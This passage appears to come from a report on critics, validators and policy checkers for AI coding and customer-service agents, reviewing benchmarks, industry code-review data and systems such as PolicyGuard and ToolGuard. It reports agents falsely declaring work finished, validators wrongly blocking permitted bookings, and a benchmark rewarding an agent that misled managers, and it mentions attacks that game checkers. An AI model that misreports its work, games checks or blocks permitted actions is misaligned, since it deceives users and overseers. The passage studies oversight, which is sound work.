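Initial instructions and reminders are worth trying first, since some raised accuracy while lowering cost. On SWE-bench, reminders after each edit, marked as automated messages, raised accuracy by 3.6 points and cut cost by more than 10%. When the same reminders were written as if they came from the user, they lowered accuracy slightly on SWE-bench but raised it by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench, so small differences in presentation can matter as much as the choice of layer.

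### A repair and a missed deadline

One Terminal-Bench task was to translate a program into Python from COBOL, an old business programming language. The program processes transactions between account holders and updates files of accounts, books and transactions. The Python version had to produce exactly the same files as the original.

Qwen3.7-Max wrote the Python version and tested it with valid and invalid transactions. The results matched, and the agent declared the task done.

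The critic then ran both programs on a transaction with only three digits in the amount field, which normally has ten. The resulting balance was negative, and the Python program wrote it as -1999998820. The COBOL program wrote 1999998820 because its field had room for ten digits but no sign. The minus sign made the Python program's output file 103 bytes long instead of 102 and shifted everything after it by one byte.

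The critic reported that the minus sign had made the balance too long for its field. The agent reproduced the problem with the critic's input, changed the calculation and formatting so the balance never carried a sign, and reran the comparison. All three files matched, and the program passed the official tests. In a run without a critic, the same model also tried a valid and an invalid transaction and found no differences, but its program failed the official tests because the accounts file did not match.

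Silently dropping the minus sign from a balance was correct here because the task was to copy the old program's behaviour, although it would be a serious bug in most new software. A critic that relied on general accounting principles might have approved the wrong version. This critic ran the original program, so its standard of correctness did not depend on either model's judgement.

Another task shows that an agent can fail even when the critic correctly identifies a fault. GLM-5.2 had to write a function that runs several jobs at once and lets the running jobs finish their cleanup if the user cancels. The critic started two jobs, cancelled them and found that neither had completed its cleanup. It explained the fault correctly, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing a repair, and the program failed the official cancellation test. Without a critic, the same model also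 failed that test, after its own tests had passed and it had reported that the function was finished.

A harness should therefore start the review while there is still time for repairs. Zhang and colleagues tested self-checks in which the harness either waited for the agent to finish before rejecting its work, or rejected the work at 80% of the time limit if the agent had not already stopped. The earlier rejection raised the average gain from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench. If time still runs out, the harness can attach the critic's objection to the delivered work, so that the user knows about the unrepaired cancellation fault.

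### What the critic should see

Zhang and colleagues varied what the critic saw and how it checked the work. Some critics saw only the task and the agent's changes, while others also saw the full record of the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. A "task-first" critic worked from the requirements alone. A "claim-guided" critic also looked for the agent's assumptions and claims such as "tested" or "done", and tried to disprove each one.

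| Critic's approach | Material | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-guided | Task and changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task-first | Task and changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Claim-guided | Full record as well | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Task-first | Full record as well | +9.5 | +3.9 |

The full record helped both approaches on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, it improved the claim-guided critic's result by one point but lowered the task-first critic's by 2.7 points. It also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive. Results may differ between the benchmarks because Terminal-Bench tasks often involve configuring a server or installing software, and a list of changed files may not show all of that work. A SWE-bench repair changes only the project's code, and the critic can read those changes directly.

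The researchers also built *VisualBench*, a set of 18 tasks with visual results such as a playable game or an animated poster. In blind comparisons, people judged each result against one that the same model had produced without the extra check. The researchers report a net preference, based on how often the checked version won and lost, of 21.2 points when the critic saw only the task and the changes, and 13.2 when it saw the full record. Requiring the critic to look at the rendered result raised these figures to 23.8 and 21.6.

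One model, Qwen3.8-Max, produced much of this effect, with net preferences between 71 and 92 points. The other six models averaged about 11 points when the critic saw only the task and changes, and about 4 when it saw the full record. When visual inspection was compulsory, the averages were about 13 and 10. Excluding Qwen3.8-Max therefore reduces the benefit of a critic to about half or less, but critics that saw only the task and changes still did better in both cases.

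Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default. This seems right on grounds of cost, if the critic can also run the code. For tasks with important effects outside the code, the Terminal-Bench results are a reason to try giving it the full record. It might be better to supply the commands and their output without the agent's reasoning, but none of the 17 designs did this.

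### More rounds or more critics

A builder can add reviews by repeating them after each repair or by asking several critics to review the same version. In the repeated reviews, the critic received its earlier checklist and feedback, and was told to draw up a new list of requirements first and to retest the agent's repairs. In the parallel reviews, each critic had its own context and could not see the others' assessments. The agent received all the objections together and made one set of repairs, which no critic reviewed.

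Zhang and colleagues tested both on Terminal-Bench, using claim-guided critics that were given the task and the changes. The last column shows the extra cost per extra task solved, compared with a single review.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per run | Extra cost per additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | – |
| Two critics | 64.4% | $0.60 | $7.60 |
| Two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | $4.80 |
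| Four critics | 65.8% | $0.62 | $4.80 |
| Four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | $8.80 |

Runs with four parallel critics did almost as well as runs with four rounds of criticism and cost about a fifth less. The critics cost about $0.14 per run in both cases. The savings came from the agent, which resumed work after each round but only once after the parallel reviews. The costs are somewhat noisy, since doubling the number of critics from two to four added only two cents.

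Several critics can also raise more false alarms than one, because a single objection was enough to send the work back. If each critic wrongly objected to 10% of correct solutions and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of four would object to 34% of them (1 − 0.9⁴). If the critics tended to make the same mistakes, this figure would be lower, but they would also find fewer additional errors.

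The effect also varied between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. The drop could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to run another round with that model. A builder can start with one critic and add more only if tests with the actual agent show a benefit.

### Does independence explain the gain?

The critic's advantage over the best self-check is less certain than the averages suggest. That self-check was the early, unconditional rejection, which brought the agents to 61.1% on Terminal-Bench and 77.2% on SWE-bench. The four critic designs reached 62.0% to 64.6% and 74.9% to 77.5%. (Final accuracy is the fairer comparison here, because the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes had a separate Terminal-Bench baseline of 56.8%, while the other designs shared one of 55.1%.)

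Each design had roughly 600 runs per benchmark across the seven models. If the runs were independent, the difference between two designs on Terminal-Bench would have a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. The best critic's 3.5-point lead there is therefore only suggestive, and its 0.3-point lead on SWE-bench is too small to distinguish from noise. Repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way, which reduces the noise on these particular tasks. But with only about 30 tasks per benchmark, another selection of tasks could give quite different results.

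The researchers also chose tasks partly by how well models did on them without added checks, to get a mix of easy, intermediate and hard tasks, including some with room for improvement. This is a sensible way to make differences easier to see, but the gains may be smaller in a pipeline where the agent already succeeds at most of its work.

The gains varied widely between models. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash gained nothing from the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes, and GLM-5.2 gained nothing from the task-first critic that saw only the changes. On SWE-bench, GLM-5.2 lost 3.4 points with a task-first critic that saw the full record.

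Kimi-K2.7-Code gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points on SWE-bench from the four critics. For the other six models, the critics raised accuracy by only 1.9 to 4.8 points on average, less than the 6.7 points from early rejection, the best self-check. The critic's strongest advantage on SWE-bench was its low cost.

Some gains may also reflect baseline scores that were low by chance. On Terminal-Bench, both of the larger Qwen models improved by at least 3.6 points under all 17 designs. They may respond well to any request to check their work, but if their baseline scores were unusually low, every design would have looked better than it was.

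Even where the critic clearly helped, it is hard to tell why. The critic was a different model, it worked in a fresh context, and its job was to find faults instead of finishing the task. It also had much longer instructions than any of the self-checks, including a list of common blind spots and a procedure for building a checklist. An agent given the same instructions in its original session might have found some of the same errors.

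One pair of runs by MiniMax-M2.5 makes this plausible. The agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines containing an internet address. It assumed, in both its pattern and its tests, that the date always came after the address. In one run, the critic tried a line with the date first and exposed the error. In the other, the harness sent the agent a message that its work was incomplete, with no evidence. The agent wrote 26 more tests, all of which passed, then tried a line with the date first and found the error itself. Both runs ended with a correct pattern, so for this error the agent needed a reason to keep looking, but not a critic to supply the missing case.

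An agent can damage its own work while testing it, though. When asked to recheck a server that publishes files from two branches of a project, Kimi-K2.7-Code added test text to both branches and left it there. Its work failed, while the same model's run without the request had passed. A critic that keeps its tests in a separate folder is less likely to cause this kind of failure.

Researchers could isolate the cause by giving the same detailed instructions to the agent in its original session, the same model in a new session, and a different model in a new session. The critic's model family alone does not explain the results, because the two Qwen actors, which come from the same developer as the critic, gained more than the other models on Terminal-Bench but less on SWE-bench.

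### AI reviewers at work

Software companies already use AI critics to review their own code. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request* (or *merge request*), which others review before it becomes part of the shared program. The reviewer may be an AI system whose comments the developer can accept, dispute or ignore. Three companies have published figures about their own systems, which they have an interest in promoting.

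Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search a change for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. It finds something in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 altered lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

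*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a cheaper system at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Up to seven specialised reviewers check code changes, each covering an area such as security, performance, documentation or compliance with the company's engineering rules. A coordinator removes duplicate and doubtful findings. It can also approve or block a change, so the system is a gate as well as a critic.

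In 30 days, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The average review cost $1.19, and half finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Authors revise their changes and each version gets a new review, so the average cost per merge request was about $3.25. Small changes get fewer reviewers and a cheaper coordinator, so reviews of the most trivial ones average $0.20, compared with $1.68 for full reviews.

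The reviewers produced 159,103 findings and classified 7,425 of them as critical. That is about $21 of computing per critical finding, if every one was real and new. Some probably were not new, because when the system reviews the next version, it repeats any finding that the author has not fixed.

Neither company's count of comments shows how many were right. Anthropic says its engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they may not bother to mark bad comments they ignore. Cloudflare's engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of merge requests, but most findings do not block a change, and an author may find it quicker to satisfy a mistaken objection than to override it.

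OpenAI's engineers designed their reviewer to stay quiet when in doubt. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take an hour to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 15% chance of being correct. A comment correcting a spelling mistake in a private notebook might save 2 minutes, which is less than the time needed to check it, so it isn't worth making even if it is certainly right.

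The reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole project and could run code than when it saw only the changed lines. This fits the recommendation by Zhang and colleagues that the critic start from the changes but be able to run the program.

### Comments that lead to changes

At OpenAI, authors respond to the reviewer's comments with a code change in 52.7% of cases. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely on its own, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both, although it uses the same underlying model as the coding agent. But these rates cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't account for errors the model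 might overlook both when writing and when reviewing.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. As the reviewer's computing budget shrank, the share of bugs it found fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. This test, too, leaves out bugs that nobody had yet found.

Outside researchers have measured what happens to AI comments in open-source projects, with very different results depending on what they count.

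| Who reports it | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues, independent | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues, independent | The merged code follows the suggested code | 16.6% |

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers. Developers marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. But a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, or fix a problem and forget to mark it. The researchers also read 470 unresolved discussions in which the code's author had replied. In 114 the author accepted the comment, in 112 the author explained that the code was intentional, and in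 67 the comment was wrong.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes the same distinction between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the underlying problem, which is the only one of the three that improves the program.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure, checking whether the merged program had moved closer to the replacement code in a reviewer's comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of 25,673 from people. Not all of the rejected AI suggestions were wrong. In a sample of 383 that had received a reply, 28.7% were incorrect, while in 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. Human reviewers also write fewer suggestions and know the project better, so they may comment only when they are fairly sure.

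Reviews of AI-written code by AI made up only 0.3% of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected from open-source projects up to November 2025. In 94% of those reviews, the same agent product had written the code and reviewed it.

Every comment also takes up someone's time, whether or not it leads to a change. In a developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. If each check takes 5 minutes and an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, checking costs $5 per comment, several times the computing cost of an average review at Cloudflare.

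### Defects prevented

None of the three companies reports how many defects its reviewer keeps out of finished software. Trębacz and colleagues write that fewer merged changes at OpenAI have needed bug fixes, but they do not say how many fewer. Anthropic gives one example, a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken login on a live service. The reviewer flagged it, and the engineer later said they would not have noticed the problem.

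Counts of later bug fixes can mislead because they also rise when developers are busier. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined whether AI-written changes at one company needed more repairs than other changes. Their authors submitted more bug fixes in the following week, but they were busier in general and also submitted more new features. The rise in fixes exceeded the rise in features by only 0.3 percentage points, well within chance (p = 0.78). The study concerned AI authors, not AI reviewers, but a simple before-and-after count of bug fixes would have the same weakness as a measure of AI reviewers.

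A company could get a clearer answer by running its reviewer on every change, hiding the less serious comments on a random tenth of the changes, and tracing later bugs to the changes that caused them. At Cloudflare's volume, about 4,800 merge requests a month would have hidden comments. If 5% of these caused a bug, compared with 4% of the rest, the difference would be about three standard errors, so one month of changes would be enough to detect it.

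## A policy checker for customer-service agents

A customer-service agent can do exactly what a customer asks and still be wrong, because company policy may forbid it. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built a separate validator to check for such violations. They also had an agent recheck its own actions with the same model, policy and checklist, so their results help show what separation adds.

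### A simulated airline

The researchers used τ²-bench (Barres and Dong, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written company policy and tools to look up and change records. The benchmark has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as the switch for a phone's airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.

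The airline policy is 167 lines long. For example, it limits a reservation to five passengers and requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The airline's software does not enforce all of the policy's rules. The policy states twice that the software does not check whether a cancellation is allowed, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out.

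In 24 of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. The other 26 require an action, such as a booking or a flight change. A run succeeds if the records end up in the expected state and the conversation meets any further written conditions.

Kang and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as done only if all four runs succeeded. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every run would pass about 66% of tasks (0.9⁴). OpenAI's GPT 5.4, working without a checker, succeeded in 128 of 200 airline runs but completed only 23 of the 50 tasks all four times. This strict scoring suits customer service because two customers with the same request should get the same answer.

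### One booking, step by step

Before the agent handles any customer requests, a language model turns the policy into a checklist for each tool that changes records.

1. The agent proposes a booking call that contains the flights, the passengers and the payment method.
2. The harness holds the call. It gives the validator the call, the full policy, the booking checklist and the conversation, including the results of earlier lookups.
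3. The validator marks each requirement as met or not met. It finds that the agent searched for flights and showed the results, but never offered travel insurance or asked the customer to confirm a full summary.
4. The validator blocks the call and tells the agent, in one to three sentences, what is missing and what to do next. If the agent had followed the policy, the validator would have passed the call and the booking would have gone ahead.

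The agent can then offer insurance, ask for confirmation and propose the booking again. This validator is both a gate and a critic.

Its instructions give the policy priority over the checklist, so an item that does not apply should not block a call. They also tell it to accept facts such as a customer's membership level only when a lookup confirms them.

Each check is a separate request to the model, but the validator receives the conversation that produced the call. A critic can often review code using only the task and the changes, but much of the evidence for a policy check is in the conversation. Kang and colleagues divided the airline policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on what the customer and agent said or on the result of an earlier lookup.

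### Rechecking compared with a separate validator

The researchers compared three arrangements with GPT 5.4 as the agent. In one, the self-check, the harness returned each proposed change to the agent for review. Another used a separate validator, which was also GPT 5.4.

| Arrangement | Tasks done in all four runs (of 50) | Refusals (of 24) | Actions (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 23 | 18 | 5 |
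| Self-check | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Separate validator | 29 | 24 | 5 |

The whole gain was in refusals, and individual runs show the same pattern. With the separate validator, successful refusals rose from 83 of 96 to all 96, while successful actions rose only from 45 to 46 of 104. A validator can stop a forbidden cancellation, but it doesn't find the right flight or work out a complicated change for the agent.

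The self-check left four refusal tasks unreliable, and the separate validator left none. The result is promising but small. If the two arrangements were equally good and chance decided each of those four tasks, the same arrangement would do better on all four one time in eight. Kang and colleagues also tested the self-check with only one model, GPT 5.4, and one set of instructions.

The arrangements also differ in who makes the final decision. After a self-check, the agent decides whether to go ahead, but it cannot overrule the separate validator. A harness could make the self-check binding by blocking any call for which the agent marks a requirement as not met. Testing that version would show how much of the gain comes from using a separate session and how much from the power to block a call.

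Song found almost no benefit from a fresh session when models looked for planted errors. The difference may be larger here because of the kind of error. A missing confirmation is easy to recognise once a model compares the conversation with the rule, so whether the model reports it could depend more on leniency towards its own plan than on ability.

### Other models and other companies

Adding a separate validator raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36 to 39 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 24 to 30. Each model served as both agent and validator. With the validator, both handled all 24 refusals reliably. Gemini's improvement was again entirely in refusals, while Claude gained one refusal and two actions.

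GPT 5.4 improved much less in the other two domains, from 68 to 69 of 114 tasks in retail and from 22 to 23 of 114 in telecom, gains too small to distinguish from chance. Retail had only seven refusal tasks, and the agent already handled six of them reliably, so this kind of validator had little to improve.

The checklist seems to matter, since adding a separate validator without one can make a pipeline worse. When the validator had the policy but no checklist, GPT 5.4's score fell to 62 in retail and 17 in telecom, below its scores with no validator. On the airline tasks that required action, its score fell from 5 to 2.

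Checking helped a weaker agent more. GPT 5.4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, completed 18 airline tasks instead of 10 when another session of the same model checked its work. It was also a usable validator for the full GPT 5.4, which completed 26 tasks with the small model checking and 29 with the full model checking.

### Fixed rules in code

A company can instead translate its policy into ordinary program code that runs before each action. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) built such a system, ToolGuard, at IBM and describe it in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. A language model writes the code once, and after that the same call and records always lead to the same verdict. Langflow, software for building agents, already includes ToolGuard as a trial feature, described in *Policies (Beta)*.

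The quality of the code depends on how good its tests are. According to *NOMOS* (2026), a language model also writes examples of compliance and violation, and ToolGuard repairs each rule until it passes tests based on them. If the model leaves an exception out of the examples, the tests won't reveal that the code lacks it.

Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard on the same airline tasks as their own validator, PolicyGuard.

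| Agent | Checker | Refusals (of 24) | Actions (of 26) | Total (of 50) | Proposed changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 23 | – |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 26 | 74% |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 36 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 39 | 37% |
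| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 24 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 22 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 30 | 58% |

ToolGuard blocked more calls with every agent and lowered the total for two of the three. Claude reliably completed 13 of the actions without a checker but only 5 with ToolGuard, a large loss for one more reliable refusal.

The drop in completed actions is better evidence of wrongful blocking than a high block rate. Even when a customer's request is permitted, a block can be correct because the agent skipped a required step. Some of the drop may also come from poor feedback. ToolGuard returned a fixed error message, and agents often retried blindly, whereas PolicyGuard named the missing step.

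ToolGuard's code receives the proposed call and can look up the customer's profile and reservation, but in this test it did not receive the conversation. *POLICYGUIDE* (2026), by the same researchers, says that ToolGuard can use conversation history, so the comparison may not apply to other setups.

Simple rules can still help a weak agent. *NOMOS* cites an experiment in which four hand-written checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, from 29.6% to 42.0% on the airline tasks. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model compiled the airline policy into 16 rules in a single step, and the rules gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

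*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses 45 rules written in the proof language Lean for the parts of the three τ²-bench policies that a tool can enforce. People reviewed and corrected the rules, and two are stricter than the original policy. Formal code leaves no ambiguity about what a rule does, but someone still has to confirm that the rule matches what the company meant.

A company can use different approaches for different rules. Code can check the number of passengers on every booking with almost no compute, and a language model can judge whether the customer agreed to the price.

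### Why the conversation matters

Suppose two agents propose identical bookings. One customer has approved a full summary, while the other has only asked what the flight would cost. Only the first booking complies with the policy. A checker given just the booking call has to treat the two alike, so it must get one wrong, however well it reasons.

Kang and colleagues express this limit mathematically. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the earlier conversation and lookups, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the call complies once both are known. Compared with an ideal checker that sees both, the best possible checker that sees only *A* has an additional expected squared error of

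E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)].

The variance measures how much the right answer differs between conversations that lead to the same call. If 90% of identical booking calls follow a clear confirmation and 10% do not, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A gate that must pass or block these calls would either accept every unconfirmed booking or stop nine valid ones for each invalid one. The variance is zero for a rule such as the five-passenger limit, because the earlier conversation doesn't affect whether a call breaks the rule.

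The result doesn't guarantee that a validator will use the conversation well. A simple program can also check consent, without a language model, if the customer confirms by pressing a button and the company stores the confirmation.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea outside customer service, using pairs of office workflows that end in the same action, which policy allows in one and forbids in the other. For example, sending a promotional email to an outside marketing platform is routine unless an earlier step put internal prices in the draft. A model that saw only the final action detected 9% of 100 violations. With the earlier steps and relevant records, it detected 96% and accepted 94% of the permitted counterparts. The researchers designed the violations so that no single action would reveal them, so the 9% does not show how often such checks fail in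 ordinary work.

Kang and colleagues also tested the validator without a checklist after removing the messages between the customer and the agent from its input, leaving the agent's tool calls and results. Successful runs on action tasks fell from 27 of 104 to none. Successful refusals rose from 92 to 95 of 96, as one would expect from a validator that blocks almost everything.

The collapse is complete partly because the validator treats a required step as missing unless it finds evidence for it, and without the messages it can never find the customer's "yes". A more permissive validator would have let through more actions, but also more violations. The experiment also shows that access to the conversation isn't enough, since only 45 of these 104 runs succeeded with no validator.

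### Wrongful blocks and missed violations

The version with a checklist still blocked some permitted actions. In one Gemini run, the customer confirmed the changes and the payment and asked the agent to go ahead, but the validator blocked the call because the customer had not literally said "yes". Gemini completed this task in all four runs without a validator but only once with the validator. In another task, the validator required a formal insurance offer after the customer had already declined insurance, and successful runs fell from four to two.

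Some of this strictness came from the checklist. The researchers compared it with the airline policy and found that it fully covered 34 of the 43 requirements, partly covered eight and omitted one, a ban on changing cabin class after the customer has flown part of the trip. Five of the checklist's 48 items were stricter than the policy. It also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four. These problems remained after a language model had reviewed the checklist against the policy, so a company should have a person read such a list before using it.

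The validator also accepted claims from the agent that it should have checked against the records. In a Claude run, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference of $192. In a Gemini run, it accepted a flight that did not exist on the requested date. The airline's software rejected both calls, so neither changed a booking. A validator that could make its own lookups would rely less on the agent's claims.

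Customers may also give false information. In one further test, simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. In another, they falsely claimed to have completed the required steps, and in a third, the researchers planted a false approval in the airline's records. Depending on the test, GPT 5.4 handled 21 to 23 of the 24 refusals reliably with PolicyGuard, compared with 16 to 18 without it.

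### Cost and uncertainty

PolicyGuard is cheap because it runs only when an agent proposes a change. With GPT 5.4, it raised the cost of 200 airline runs from $10.83 to $13.08, an increase of about one cent per run. Since 14 more runs succeeded, each additional success cost about 16 cents. The average GPT 5.4 run took 45 seconds instead of 32. Gemini runs slowed more, from 68 seconds to 112, which a waiting customer would notice.

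The size of the benefit is uncertain. For GPT 5.4, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 2 to 24 percentage points, or 1 to 12 of the 50 tasks. For Gemini, it is 0 to 26 points. Across four further runs per task, the improvement in Claude's average success rate was 4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5.

Across all three models, PolicyGuard improved 20 task results and worsened 5, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.003). The evidence is somewhat weaker than this p-value implies, because the calculation counts each task three times, once for each model. The improvement in refusals is still convincing, with 13 results better and none worse. Actions showed no clear improvement, with 7 results better and 5 worse.

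Another language model, GPT 4.1, simulated all the customers, and they wrote in English. Real customers might give vaguer answers, change their minds or lose patience when the agent asks again about insurance. Also, 24 of the 50 airline tasks call for a refusal. A company whose customers rarely ask for anything forbidden would gain less from the checker, and wrongful blocks would matter more.

### Guiding the whole conversation

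PolicyGuard can't help with steps that come before a proposed change. When a phone has no data connection, for instance, the telecom agent may have to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, test the connection and then change another setting. The customer makes all these changes, so the agent may never propose one for the validator to check.

Kang, Yu and Hwang addressed this with PolicyGuide. A language model converts the policy into a workflow, a map of steps and branches such as "identify the customer" or "check for an unpaid bill". Before the agent answers each message, a separate validator uses the conversation and the records to work out which steps are complete. It then tells the agent what to do next for each open request. Ordinary program code stores the current position in the workflow, so the validator does not have to reconstruct it every time.

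With GPT 5.4, this raised the telecom score from 22 to 70 of 114 tasks. The retail score was 70 of 114, compared with 68 without help. On the 50 airline tasks, PolicyGuide scored 31, with 22 reliable refusals and 9 reliable actions. PolicyGuard scored 29, with 24 reliable refusals but only 5 reliable actions. The two-task difference in the airline totals could easily be chance, but the telecom gain is far too large for that.

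The researchers also tested whether the agent could use the workflow by itself. The table shows tasks done in all four runs. The sets of tasks for retail and telecom were smaller.

| Arrangement | Airline (of 50) | Retail (of 40) | Telecom (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| Agent has the workflow | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| Separate validator has only the policy text | 26 | 23 | 14 |
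| Separate validator has the workflow | 31 | 29 | 27 |

Giving the agent the workflow helped little in two domains and considerably hurt its performance in retail. A separate validator without the workflow also added little. The large telecom gain required both the validator and the workflow, perhaps because it is hard for the agent to keep track of a long procedure while talking to the customer. This is stronger evidence for separation than the original self-check comparison, although the agent given the workflow also received a reminder before every reply.

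Successful runs did not always follow the procedure. Two of the researchers wrote rules for the order of steps in telecom and applied them to 160 runs. Without a validator, 79 runs succeeded, and 28 of those followed every rule. With PolicyGuard, 88 succeeded, but only 21 of those followed every rule. With PolicyGuide, 142 succeeded and 90 of those followed every rule, which still left 52 successful runs with a procedural error.

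PolicyGuide has less power to block an agent than PolicyGuard does. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message but does not block a retry. When the researchers forced an immediate retry in 13 test cases, all 13 forbidden calls went through. Blocking only once keeps an agent from getting stuck, but a company that wants to prevent unauthorised payments should keep a binding check at the payment tool.

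The guide also costs much more, at about $0.40 per airline conversation, compared with about $0.05 for an entire run without a validator in the PolicyGuard tests. Conversations took five to six times as long. That may be acceptable for telecom repairs, but it's hard to justify in retail, where the improvement could have been due to chance.

### What the rules leave out

A checker can make an agent follow an unclear policy consistently, but the agent's decisions may still be wrong. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks depend on rules with more than one defensible reading. For example, the policy forbids flight changes on the cheapest tickets but lets customers with those tickets upgrade their cabin. It is unclear whether they can change the flight after upgrading. In the original test, the expected answer was to allow this in one task and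 refuse it in another.

The maintainers later revised 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified, but did not change the policy. Cao recommends clarifying the policy, which would also settle future cases. The company can find passages that need rewriting by looking at where a validator and an agent disagree about a rule, but it gets no warning when both models make the same choice.

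Unclear rules can also lead to unnecessary actions. The policy offers a certificate to some customers with delayed flights "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one run, GPT-5 took this to mean that the customer had to change flights to qualify, so it changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate. A compliance checker with the same reading would approve both actions, even though the expected solution left the flights alone.

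The tests can reward the wrong behaviour. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined nine tests of rule-based decisions, not including τ²-bench. In one set of tax problems, the official solution failed to replace negative amounts with zero, as the instructions required, and correcting this changed 27 of 300 answers. In another test, an agent could get full credit after telling managers the opposite of the truth about whether their budgets were sufficient, because the scoring program checked only the totals. A company that tunes a validator on such a test may teach it to block correct work.

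A validator that checks actions one at a time can miss violations of even a clear policy. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check but break the policy as a whole. Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500, and an agent issues three refunds of $200 for the same order. Each refund is below the limit, but they total $600. To catch this, the validator needs a running total for each order, which has to come from the shop's records if the refunds happened in separate conversations.

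Other errors break no rule. Suppose a customer needs to arrive before a 3 p.m. wedding, and the agent books a flight that lands at 5 p.m. The agent searches for flights, offers insurance, reads out the details and gets a "yes" from the customer, who doesn't notice the arrival time. PolicyGuard could mark every requirement as met. A quality review would catch the error only if it compared the booking with the reason for the trip.

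PolicyGuard also does not check messages sent without an action, so an agent can promise a refund and never issue it, or wrongly tell a customer that nothing can be done. To find these errors, a company could regularly review a sample of conversations that ended without any change to the customer's records.

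## When the checker is wrong

Validators can also make mistakes, as PolicyGuard did when it sometimes blocked permitted bookings. Researchers measure how often this happens by testing validators on work already known to be correct or incorrect.

### Checkers written by agents

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write checkers, which are validators in the form of programs, for 222 agent tasks. The tasks included calling tools correctly, changing a customer's records and repairing software. The model writing a checker received the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, but no reference solution. The researchers then ran the finished checkers on 4,993 hidden cases:

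- 222 *reference solutions*, one for each task
- 1,344 *valid variants*, of which 840 differ from the reference only in presentation and 504 complete the task in another way
- 2,629 *ordinary errors*, such as unfinished work or a single wrong value
- 798 *attacks*, which try to get a pass without doing the task

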